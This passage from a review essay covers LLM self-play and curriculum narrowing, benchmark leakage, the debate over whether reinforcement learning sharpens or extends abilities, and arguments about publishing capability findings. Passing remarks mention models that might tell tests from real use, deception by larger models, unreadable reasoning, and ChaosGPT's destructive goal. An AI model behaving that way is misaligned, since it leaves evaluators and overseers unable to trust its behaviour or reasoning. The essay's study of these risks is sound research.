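Narrowing is harder to notice. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a proposer with no outside correction favours clean, familiar tasks and neglects rare patterns such as subtle metaphors. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the narrowing begins early in R-Zero's training, around the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity fail to detect it. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the problem a "diversity illusion"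 and measures variety by the skills a question requires, since two questions can use different words and still exercise the same skill. Wei and colleagues give the example of a proposer that lengthens questions by adding a story but no new constraint.

Most of these systems stop improving within a few rounds. In R-Zero, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached its best score after one round and a 4-billion-parameter model after three. The larger model then fell from 49.1 to 46.5. DiagEvo's better practice questions delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Its score peaked in the fifth round, compared with the third for free exploration alone, then slipped from 72.3% to 71.4% over two more rounds.

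Even with strict filtering, improvement can stall. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks eventually qualified for training. The solver kept improving for a while by revisiting old tasks, then stopped. Loosening the filter didn't help, because the proposer had run out of tasks of suitable difficulty.

Outside information can raise the level that self-training reaches. Yu and colleagues showed the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time and added human-written questions to the solver's training. With examples drawn from 5% of a collection of 232,000, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 49.9 before training. A model trained on the full collection scored 56.0. The solver also learned directly from the human questions, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better proposals.

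The information can also come from an environment. PAE's agent learns from real websites, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a system that uses a search engine to write and answer questions without human-written training data. An interpreter provides less information, since it only shows what a program does, but its output can still reveal that the model was wrong.

DiagEvo is partial evidence against the claim that self-play needs outside tasks. It averaged 57.4% on the same nine benchmarks without any human-written questions in training, slightly above the 56.7% achieved with human examples. But the model that diagnosed errors had received further training from its developer, and the researchers used 600 labelled questions to tune the system and choose the best round, so some outside information helped them stop before the decline.

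The pretraining experiments by Cowsik and colleagues are a more direct counterexample. Their learner never trained on text, images or music, yet its predictions of all three kept improving predictably with more computing power. However, the proposer could write any computable program, and the learner started from random weights, so it still had to learn basic patterns such as copying and repetition. The results are therefore weak evidence that a capable language model could improve from its own questions in the same way.

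### Accidental reuse

In all of these cases, someone deliberately trains a model on tasks from a search. Published tasks and transcripts can also enter a later model's training data by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes. A developer's web crawler may collect a benchmark's files or a blog post explaining the solutions, and a fine-tuning dataset may include similar questions. Some developers also add test questions on purpose to raise their scores, and may not disclose it.

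A benchmark is hard to keep out of later training data once it is online. As *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains, people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, discussion forums and datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access may reach a model indirectly, for example when the model is trained on another model's output.

The clearest recent measurements come from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026). Across 20 benchmarks, the paper found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their prompts. Giving no credit for these leaked examples substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

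*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports that some filters meant to select high-quality text also increase the share of leaked test questions in the training data. The models' developers also deliberately added complete test sets late in training, which substantially affected the final scores. A discovery archive full of clear questions and worked answers might easily pass the same quality filters.

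These cases all involve ordinary benchmarks. No one appears to have measured a case of a discovery archive, or its transcripts, entering a later model's training data. ACD's tasks and logs are public, so researchers could test for this by giving newer base models the beginning of a task and checking whether they continue it word for word. A match would have to be long and distinctive to count as evidence, since a model might write a similar task without having seen the original.

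Accidental reuse would probably amplify an ability less efficiently than deliberate training. Nobody would have picked out the successful transcripts, so the model would also learn from failures and from wrong answers that the judge accepted. It might memorise the answers to particular tasks without getting better at others. That would still make the archive unreliable as a test, because a later model's high score could come from recall rather than ability.

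Leaks also make the results of deliberate self-play harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues warn that researchers can't assume a public base model is a clean starting point. Most of the self-play systems described here start from public models and report gains on well-known public benchmarks. If a base model's training data included some of the test questions, self-play could raise its score partly by improving its recall of the answers, even without using outside data.

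## Whether training on found strategies adds new abilities

A model that scores higher after self-play training may be solving problems it couldn't practically solve before, or it may just succeed more often on problems it could already solve. Researchers disagree about which happens when reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successes. If training only makes rare successes common, a developer who trains a model on the strategies it found gets a more reliable model with the same limits. But if training adds new abilities, each round could allow the next search to find strategies for tasks that were previously too hard.

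### The evidence for sharpening

Much of the dispute goes back to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested open base models, and versions of those models trained with reinforcement learning, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

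The same thing happened gradually during a single training run. Here a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model practised on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and took a test on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
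| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's average success rate yet reduce the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model could solve only A. Ideal reweighting would never lower B, but in a real network, training on one problem can reduce success on another.

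Researchers call this effect sharpening, because the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of these.

Lost variety explains part of the narrowing, but apparently not all of it. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling randomness until its output was as varied as the base model's. Given many attempts, it then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at reaching solutions it already had but doesn't give it new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate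 well above the base model's at every number of attempts.

### Weaknesses of the test

Some of the base models' late successes could be luck, since 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given AIME question 64% of the time. Base models also benefit more from luck because their answers vary more. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that one base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, while its trained version gave 8.0.

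Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the pattern. They removed the AIME questions that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and the pattern stayed much the same. They also read the correct solutions to the hardest remaining questions. Of the six questions they could judge, the base model had at least one valid solution to five and the trained model to four. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems, the base model had one to 24 and the trained model to 23. These samples are small, but the programming results show the same pattern, and passing a full set of program tests by chance is very hard. Luck therefore seems unlikely to be the main explanation.

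The choice of k is a harder problem. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. So when two curves cross at k = 256, we learn which model is better for someone who can make 256 attempts and recognise a right answer, but not the full set of problems that either model could solve.

The benchmarks may also have left little to discover. The base model in the table above solved 96.2% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, within 256 attempts, so no training method could have added more than 3.8 points. Omni-MATH had much more room for improvement, since the base model solved only 69.1% of its test problems in the same number of attempts. Even so, models trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, which a ceiling can't explain. But both benchmarks test a kind of mathematics that base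 models have probably seen a lot of, so there may still have been little new to discover.

### What short training changes

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen mathematics model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after training. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. Its average success rate was 23.5% with one attempt, 78% with eight and 100% with 64, so it could already solve all 29.

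This is clear evidence of sharpening, though on easy cases, where the base model already succeeds about one time in four. It provides little evidence about problems that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

Much of the gain in Du and colleagues' main experiments came from formatting answers correctly rather than from better mathematics. The reward required the right answer inside a particular wrapper, and a short training run raised the share of answers that met both requirements from 5.0% to 17.5%. When they ignored the wrapper, accuracy had risen only from 27.5% to 30.8%. They could get about the same improvement without training by strengthening a few of the base model's internal features, which mostly had to do with formatting and the layout of steps.

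Putting a few worked examples in the prompt also partly substituted for training. On GSM8K, the examples raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training reached 61.4%. Prompting alone produced almost all of training's gain on GSM8K but only about a third of it on MATH-500, the harder test.

Longer training did somewhat more. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy ignoring the wrapper rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, in which case the model answered about 13 more correctly. The model did reason better, but the scores are for single attempts, and the base model might have found the same answers with more tries.

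### A few decisions

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues asked where in an answer the improvement arises. They ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. At each step, a program compared the two models' most likely tokens. If they differed, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. This hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Its success rate on one attempt was 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one.

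Even when only four percent of tokens are borrowed, an early one can change everything that follows, because the base model has to continue from each one. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to recover 35% of the gain. But the researchers couldn't recover the rest by copying the trained model's habits. When they made the base model write "Wait" at fixed points, as the trained model often does before checking its work, the success rate fell to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned when a check is useful, which a simple rule doesn't capture. In a sample of successful answers, most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, not reflective words.

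The more important result for this dispute came from giving all three systems many attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns of results repeat the pattern Yue and colleagues found: the trained model no longer leads at 256 attempts. But the hybrid scored 6.1 points higher than the trained model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model was nearly as large but less certain, since the interval just includes zero. The hybrid also runs both models at every token, so each attempt takes more compute.

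Zhang, Lu and colleagues say that this doesn't prove the existence of reasoning paths the base model lacked. It does weaken one step in the argument for sharpening, which is measuring what training added by how many problems the trained model solves at large k. Training may have taught the model useful choices while also making its answers less varied. The loss of variety could then offset a real gain, leaving the trained model's pass@256 unchanged.

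### The evidence for extension

Researchers can more easily tell whether training has extended a model's abilities when they know everything the model learned beforehand. To ensure this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on program-generated arithmetic word problems, each requiring a known number of operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right, which removes nearly all lucky guesses.

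The models first learned problems with 2 to 10 operations, then underwent reinforcement learning on one of four difficulty ranges, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20. On problems of the length they already knew, the training produced the sharpening that Yue and colleagues would predict, since all four versions improved with one attempt per problem and none improved with 128.

By contrast, training on longer problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. Scores improved both on new problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Training on problems that were much too hard didn't produce this benefit.

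Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only if pre-training left room for improvement by not covering the tasks heavily, and the practice tasks are at the model's "edge of competence". They use this term for tasks that are difficult for the model but not yet out of reach.

Pre-training that leaves room for improvement still needs to include some examples of the subject. In another of their experiments, the models had to apply their arithmetic to a second kind of story. Reinforcement learning achieved this when at least 1% of the pre-training data consisted of very simple problems with that kind of story, but failed when the share was 0.1% or zero.

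Practice on one task could bring a harder one into reach by making each step more reliable. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a five-step solution 0.24% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, that rises to 16.8%. This example comes from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who tested the idea on made-up systems of symbols, including one based on the rotors of an Enigma machine.

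Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average for this group was about 60%. Training never rewarded a complete chain, so the models can't simply have become more likely to repeat rewarded chains. They got better at the single operations, which let them complete whole chains. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as amplifying abilities at the level of steps and creating them at the level of whole tasks.

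It is less clear whether the base models were really incapable. The supposedly incapable model in the worked example has a success rate of 0.24%, which gives it a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so it would probably have passed a longer test. The training run made roughly 100,000 attempts, if each batch held 128 problems. If we compare the base model's chances with the number of attempts in training, as the rule requires, the worked example is elicitation. But if the model had started at 5% per step, it would have completed the chain about once in 3.2 million attempts, and the same kind of training would have created a capability. The mechanism can therefore elicit a capability or create one, depending on how weak the steps were and how many of them the task needs.

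Llama and Gemma models also lost some single-step skills they had already mastered, while Qwen models lost very little. Training to maximise the average reward doesn't ensure that a model keeps any particular skill.

The largest reported gains on ordinary benchmarks come from a curriculum. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had the current model attempt every practice problem up to 256 times to measure how hard each one was for it. They then trained the model on problems within a chosen range of difficulty, and repeated the process twice. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

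The base models had failed 538 problems within 256 attempts, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. But the total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the curriculum models must also have failed 38 problems that the base models had solved. The base models might also have solved some of the 226 with more attempts. A model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and would probably succeed in a second batch.

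A more serious difficulty is that the models learned from a teacher model as well as from their own successes. In each round, Cai and colleagues trained them on 20 to 43 solutions that the teacher wrote for problems at or beyond the limit of what they could solve. That is very little data, but the experiments on password-locked models showed that a handful of good demonstrations can unlock a lot of ability. Cai and colleagues compared the full method only with the base models and ordinary reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the teacher contributed.

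The starting scores are also strangely low. Their Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 on one attempt before training, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base on the same benchmark. The test set-up, perhaps the prompt or a limit on answer length, may have lowered the scores. If so, part of the improvement could come from the models learning to handle that set-up.

### How far the conditions reconcile the two sides

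The edge-of-competence condition follows partly from how the training works. GRPO, which most of these experiments used, learns only from problems where some attempts succeed and others fail, and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) also identifies a lack of successes as a point where training stalls. For a group of G independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, Cai and colleagues give the chance of getting at least one success and at least one failure as

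1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts per problem, a common choice, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group of eight provides a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts is almost useless for training, and so is one it has mastered. But GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. A single success in eight attempts counts about seven times as much as each success when seven of the eight attempts succeed.

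This explains why practice at the edge of a model's ability is efficient, but not why it should extend what the model can do. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that such practice makes individual steps more accurate, which makes longer chains feasible, and that those chains then start to provide a training signal too. Zhang, Neubig and Yue therefore recommend retesting the pool of tasks from time to time, because tasks that were too hard will become learnable.

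They argue that their two conditions resolve the dispute. In their view, Yue and colleagues saw no extension because they tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, while researchers who used unfamiliar synthetic tasks saw large gains. This explanation fits most of the evidence here. GSM8K is a familiar test, so sharpening should dominate on it, while extension should be possible on the invented symbol systems.

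It fits the Omni-MATH results less well. In practice, Zhang, Neubig and Yue define edge tasks as those a model fails in one attempt but solves within some larger number of attempts. Before training, the Qwen model solved 9.9% of its practice problems on the first attempt, on average, and 67.2% within 256 attempts. By that definition, more than half of its practice problems were at the edge, yet its pass@256 fell after training.

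One reply is that eight attempts per problem were too few to get a signal from many of those problems. In line with this, Yue and colleagues found that pass@k improved slightly with 32 attempts per problem during training, although the base model still scored higher at large k. Another reply is that pre-training had already covered this kind of mathematics. That may be true, but outsiders rarely know what a base model was trained on, and the explanation is circular if the only sign that a subject was well covered is that reinforcement learning failed to extend the model.

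The two sides also use different standards for what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues count a problem as solvable by a model if any of up to 1,024 attempts succeeds, while the experiments on synthetic tasks stop at 128. The base models might have shown some of the apparently new abilities if they had been given 1,024 attempts.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own successes seems to sharpen existing abilities by default. It can extend what the model does in practice if the model already has the component skills and the tasks get harder as it improves. The synthetic experiments support this fairly well, but the evidence from ordinary benchmarks is much weaker because the best result relied on a teacher. None of these experiments used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, so they are only indirect evidence of what the leading companies' much larger training runs can do.

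### What this suggests about self-exploration loops

A self-exploration loop that adapts its tasks to the model being tested in effect searches for tasks at the limit of what the model can do. Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) does this when it revises its drafts, and R-Zero does it through the proposer's reward. Such a loop may therefore produce the kind of training data that extends a model's abilities, even if its designers only wanted to measure the model. This is an inference from separate lines of research, and none of the studies discussed here has tested it.

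Training on the strategies ACD finds may not add new abilities, because five attempts per task are too few to distinguish a task at the edge of the model's ability from one far beyond it. A developer who wanted training data would have to run the model perhaps a hundred more times on each failed task.

The loop may also miss tasks that pre-training covered thinly. Its novelty filter compares a proposal with the archive, not with the subject's training data, and a scientist model tends to write about topics from its own training data. But the scientist model can easily write tasks that combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways, and Wang and colleagues' models improved on that kind of task.

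Most self-play systems stopped improving within a few rounds, which is slight evidence that training mainly made them more reliable at what they could already do. But their developers mostly reported success on single attempts, which can improve whether or not a system gains new abilities.

A fairly simple experiment could test the inference. Researchers would run a loop on an open base model, using only tasks that a program can check and no solutions from a stronger model. The model would attempt each task 256 times, and the researchers would then train three copies of it with equal computing power. One copy would train on the loop's edge tasks, one on a random sample of the loop's tasks, and one on human-written problems with the same success rates as the edge tasks. Invented symbol systems would be a good subject because the researchers could be confident that pre-training hadn't covered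 them.

The test would use new tasks that the base model had failed in, say, 10,000 attempts. The base model would get another 10,000 attempts as a control, because some of its failures would have been bad luck. If the copy trained on edge tasks solved many more of these tasks than the base model did in its second batch, training would have extended what the model could do in practice. If it also beat the copy trained on random tasks, the choice of difficulty would have mattered. If the copy trained on human-written problems did just as well, the loop would be a convenient source of suitable tasks but would have no special advantage. If all three copies improved only on tasks the base model could already solve, training on the loop's discoveries would have made known abilities more reliable without adding any.

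## Publishing a found capability

A discovery kept in a skill library or a model's weights helps only people who can use that library or model, but publishing it can help anyone, including people the discoverer would never have chosen to help. Nobody can undo the publication. This kind of help is usually called uplift, the increase in what a person or group can do once they have a model, method or finding.

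### What a publication gives its readers

A paper about a newly found capability may report that a model has it, and may include a scored task that tests for it, the method used to elicit it, and transcripts or other data from the successful attempts.

Knowing only that a model can do a task helps people decide what to try. A developer who had given up on the task may return to it, an investor may fund it, and a government may start preparing for it. Someone who only has a much weaker model gains very little. To measure the effect, researchers could ask several teams to get a model to do something difficult, truthfully tell half of them that another team had succeeded, and compare how often and how quickly each half succeeded.

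A scored task mostly helps people who build models and scaffolds. They can use it to check whether each change improved their system, and if a program does the scoring, its scores can serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. A fair test of this benefit would give the scoring program to one of two similar teams, then compare their systems on new tasks of the same kind. The tasks have to be new because published ones can end up in training data.

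Ordinary users gain most from the method because they can often copy a prompt or skill file into the model they already use. This kind of uplift is also the easiest to measure, by running the same model with and without the method for the same number of attempts. Xie and colleagues ran nearly this test when they gave one robot-controlling model the skill files that another had written.

Transcripts are most useful to someone who can fine-tune a model that already has the ability, because one good example is sometimes enough to unlock it. The experiment suggested earlier for discovery logs, which compares related and unrelated transcripts, would also measure how much they help.

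For a reader who has the same model and can check its answers, a published solution is worth about as much as the search it saves. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, finding a success takes 1/p attempts on average. Most successes in the archive from Automated Capability Discovery take few attempts to reproduce, and a large company could cheaply rerun the whole search, so publishing the archive saved such a company almost nothing. But if a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a transcript of the success saves about 10,000 attempts, and the reader also learns that the task was worth trying that many times.

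Publication can also change who is ahead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the worry a government might have that sharing safety research could advance AI capabilities everywhere from the worry that it could help a rival catch up. The paper adds that evaluating what a model can do with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may itself expose sensitive information.

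A published method that makes a capability cheaper can spread it without helping smaller groups catch up with the largest companies. The smaller groups can afford the capability for the first time, but the largest companies can use the same savings to develop it further.

### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano made the most detailed argument for publishing capability findings in 2023. At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team (now METR) tested what agents built on models such as GPT-4 and Claude could do. He argued that sharing what these agents can and can't do reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also attracts investment. His argument covered sharing tasks, results, discussion of strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. He also thought his colleagues should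 eventually be more willing to share transcripts.

Christiano started from the premise that better agents are neutral or perhaps good for safety. An agent built around a language model works through steps that people can read and judge. If the scaffold handles more of the task, a smaller model can reach the same level of ability, and he thought smaller models were less likely to deceive their developers.

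If companies spend billions on larger models and very little on agents, easy improvements to agents pile up, and somebody may later make them all at once with a much stronger model. Christiano called this an overhang. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later, because people would already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

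Whether that is a good trade depends on how useful the later time is. If a fraction c of each day comes back, and a later day is v times as useful as a day now, the trade is worthwhile when c × v is greater than 1. A later day therefore has to be more than twice as useful if half a day is returned, and more than five times as useful if 0.2 days are returned. Christiano guessed that a later day would be about twice as useful for technical safety research, which makes the trade roughly even if half a day is returned, and thought the ratio might be higher for policy. This fits his stated ambivalence about faster progress on agents and his hesitancy to pursue it deliberately.

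Christiano's next premise was that understanding AI's capabilities is very valuable. Developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security. Governments respond largely to what AI can do, so they may act too late if they don't know. Even a careful developer could wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

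Christiano also had to show that publishing improves understanding more than it speeds up progress. The people building AI already know its abilities well, he argued, so a report mostly informs everyone else. Extra enthusiasm doesn't speed up progress much when companies are already short of chips and trained staff. People also tend to find useful ideas without a report. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that it did better when it reasoned in writing. Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harms, but called this a wild guess.

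His last premise was that publishers should weigh their best estimates of the harms and benefits rather than assume silence is safe, because keeping the public ignorant could also end in catastrophe. He accepted that a small group shouldn't act against the general view of the risk, but believed most safety researchers favoured sharing.

The conclusion can hold even if some of this is false. Christiano later wrote that someone could support sharing either because they value public understanding or because they want better agents of this kind. The first reason is stronger, but it depends heavily on the guess that the benefits are five to ten times the costs. Someone who thought the benefits were a fifth as large and the costs twice as large would get a ratio between 0.5 and 1 and decide not to share. Nobody has measured either quantity, so estimates could easily differ by that much.

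### Objections to the case

Several readers doubted that better agents would be safer. One expected companies to train agents end to end, rewarding them for completing long tasks in complicated environments, and thought the results would be very hard to audit. He also pointed out that breaking tasks into parts hardly improved performance at the time, but still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Christiano replied that models already did much better when they reasoned in writing, and offered to bet that the advantage would grow.

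Christiano and the critic were both partly right. Models such as DeepSeek's R1 rely on long written reasoning, as Christiano expected. But their developers use reinforcement learning to produce it, which is closer to what the critic expected, and rewarding right answers doesn't by itself keep the reasoning readable. Another reader had warned that once agents could do valuable work, companies would improve them by any available means, whether or not people could still follow what the agents were doing. The safety advantage of a published agent design may therefore be temporary.

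Another objection was that whether evaluators amplify a danger depends on what people would have tried anyway. The example was ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent told to destroy humanity. If evaluators try something similar under controlled conditions shortly before the public does, they learn about the danger and speed its arrival very little. But they may create the danger themselves if they build a much better version than anyone else would have built. They can't always tell in advance which they are doing.

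How much sooner publication gives others a capability depends heavily on how many groups are searching for it. Suppose ten other groups are looking, each would need five years on average to find it, and a discovery is equally likely at any time. One of them will find it after an average of six months. Publishing it today would give it to the rest about six months early, assuming the group that found it would also have published. With only one other group, the average gain is five years. In practice, groups tend to follow the same leads and fail together, so the first discovery would probably take longer than this calculation suggests.

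A reader also worried that companies would compete for the highest score, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluations team replied that it had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also makes it harder to compare models. This seems a good compromise when the purpose is to inform the public, because it shows what AI can do without giving companies a ranking to compete over.

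Another comment warned that secrecy could leave safety researchers behind while everyone else discussed the latest methods freely, and noted that the first autonomous agents had surprised many of them. A different comment raised the opposite concern, asking what to do if an evaluation happened to reveal a large improvement. Christiano's argument doesn't settle that case, since he was defending the release of small improvements.

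### Whether the benchmark matters more than the scaffold

A later exchange concerned which part of a publication speeds up progress most. A researcher testing whether language models can do science planned to give them a few examples or some ordinary fine-tuning, but was reluctant to keep refining a scaffold. The researcher feared finding and publishing a way to make the models better at science.

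The reply was that the benchmark, and any good results on it, would drive progress much more than the scaffold would. When Sakana AI published a system that automated research, for example, the exact scaffold mattered less than the common knowledge that language models could carry out a rough version of the whole process. The other examples were OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. These results showed other developers that using more computing power on each answer was a promising direction.

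The person making this argument wasn't sure whether hard benchmarks do more harm than good. The answer depends largely on whether the largest companies already have equally good private tests, in which case a public one adds little. The researcher conceded that the argument might be right, but was sceptical of any reasoning that would count against all testing, because choosing suitable safety measures requires knowing what models can do.

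Neither side had measured anything. Their examples also combine the effect of a scored task with the effect of news. Sakana AI's case involves only news. Most of FrontierMath's problems are private, so outsiders could learn from OpenAI's score but couldn't train on those problems.

Later experiments with skill libraries somewhat support the view that benchmarks matter more. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a model with a reliable check could write much of the method itself. This makes a published scored task more valuable than it was a few years ago, when people had to build the scaffold. But a working skill file is still more useful than a test for someone who just wants to use a capability today.

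### Cotra's survey

If several groups could each release a dangerous finding, the most optimistic group tends to decide whether it is released. This is called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups have the finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra's team at the funder Open Philanthropy, where she was a senior program officer, was preparing two calls for research proposals on better ways to measure what language models can do in the real world. She worried because she expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but she thought the benefits outweighed the harm. Before going ahead, she asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI whether it was a good idea.

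Thirty of the 47 people answered. Twenty-five were positive or leaning positive, one was leaning negative, and four had no idea. Their first reactions had been more mixed, with 16 liking the idea immediately and 11 feeling torn. Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, supporters would still have been a majority, at 25 of the 47.

Some of the support was conditional. One respondent thought small fine-tuning projects were probably good but opposed anything like a $5 million run that trained a leading model in many game environments. Another, who had no settled view, feared that evaluations would give people a false sense of security and doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to a dangerous result.

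The survey's design is open to serious criticism. One reader objected that an independent party should have run it. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the 47 people herself, and began her request by explaining what she wanted to launch. The form acknowledged that answers weren't anonymous, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason to be agreeable. Cotra disclosed that she was married to Christiano, which made his evaluations team ineligible for the money. Their marriage also means that the best-known argument for sharing and the best-known survey on it aren't fully independent.

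The results are reasonable evidence that Open Philanthropy wasn't acting against the general view of its community. They are much weaker evidence on whether to publish a particular discovery, because Cotra asked about funding measurements in general. They also provide no evidence about how much such work speeds up AI.

### The OpenDevin grant

At least two grants under the call for agent benchmarks went to professors who were also developing agents. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark led by Graham Neubig that covers web-based office and software work. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, which was building the open-source software agent OpenDevin. OpenDevin later became OpenHands, one of the scaffolds in the SkillsBench tests. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal is to build intelligent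 agents.

A critic objected that a funder concerned about the dangers of AI was paying people to advance it. Open Philanthropy had anticipated this objection when it announced the calls. Max Nadeau explained then that people building a benchmark often have to put some effort into building a capable agent to show accurately what existing models can do. He expected most of the work to go into measurement rather than raising scores.

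A benchmark run with a poor agent would make the model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous if people rely on the result, so evaluators have good reason to build a good agent. But they could keep it private, whereas an open-source company normally publishes its improvements. One commenter thought the Carnegie Mellon grant might be directly funding OpenDevin and asked for more transparency. Nobody in the discussion showed that any of the money had gone into the agent itself.

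Another commenter defended the principle behind the grants, arguing that people who do both useful and harmful work may be worth funding for the useful part, and that it is unusually easy to tell whether someone has built a good benchmark. The commenter thought developers who want a target would probably have found one just as good without a new benchmark, while the public would learn something from it. The commenter was still mildly sceptical of the grants, mainly because many benchmarks are disappointing.

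OpenDevin would make a good case study because its code history is public. Researchers could look for changes that began as work on the benchmark, then test how much each one improved the agent on other tasks, but no one seems to have done this.

### The nearest thing to a measurement

Christiano's ratio, Cotra's survey and the argument about benchmarks are all opinion, though much of it is well informed. Laboratory experiments have measured how much a skill file or a demonstration helps a particular model. But no one appears to have measured how much sooner the field reached some level of ability because somebody published a capability finding.

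The closest attempt concerns how models like GPT-3 spread. OpenAI had published many of GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the size of the training steps. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, based its settings for GPT-NeoX-20B on them. A researcher who studied the case guessed that this shortened the project by two weeks, with a 90% confidence interval from zero to six weeks. The researcher also estimated that publishing all the hyperparameters of such a model saves between 1% and 20% of the computing cost of replicating it.

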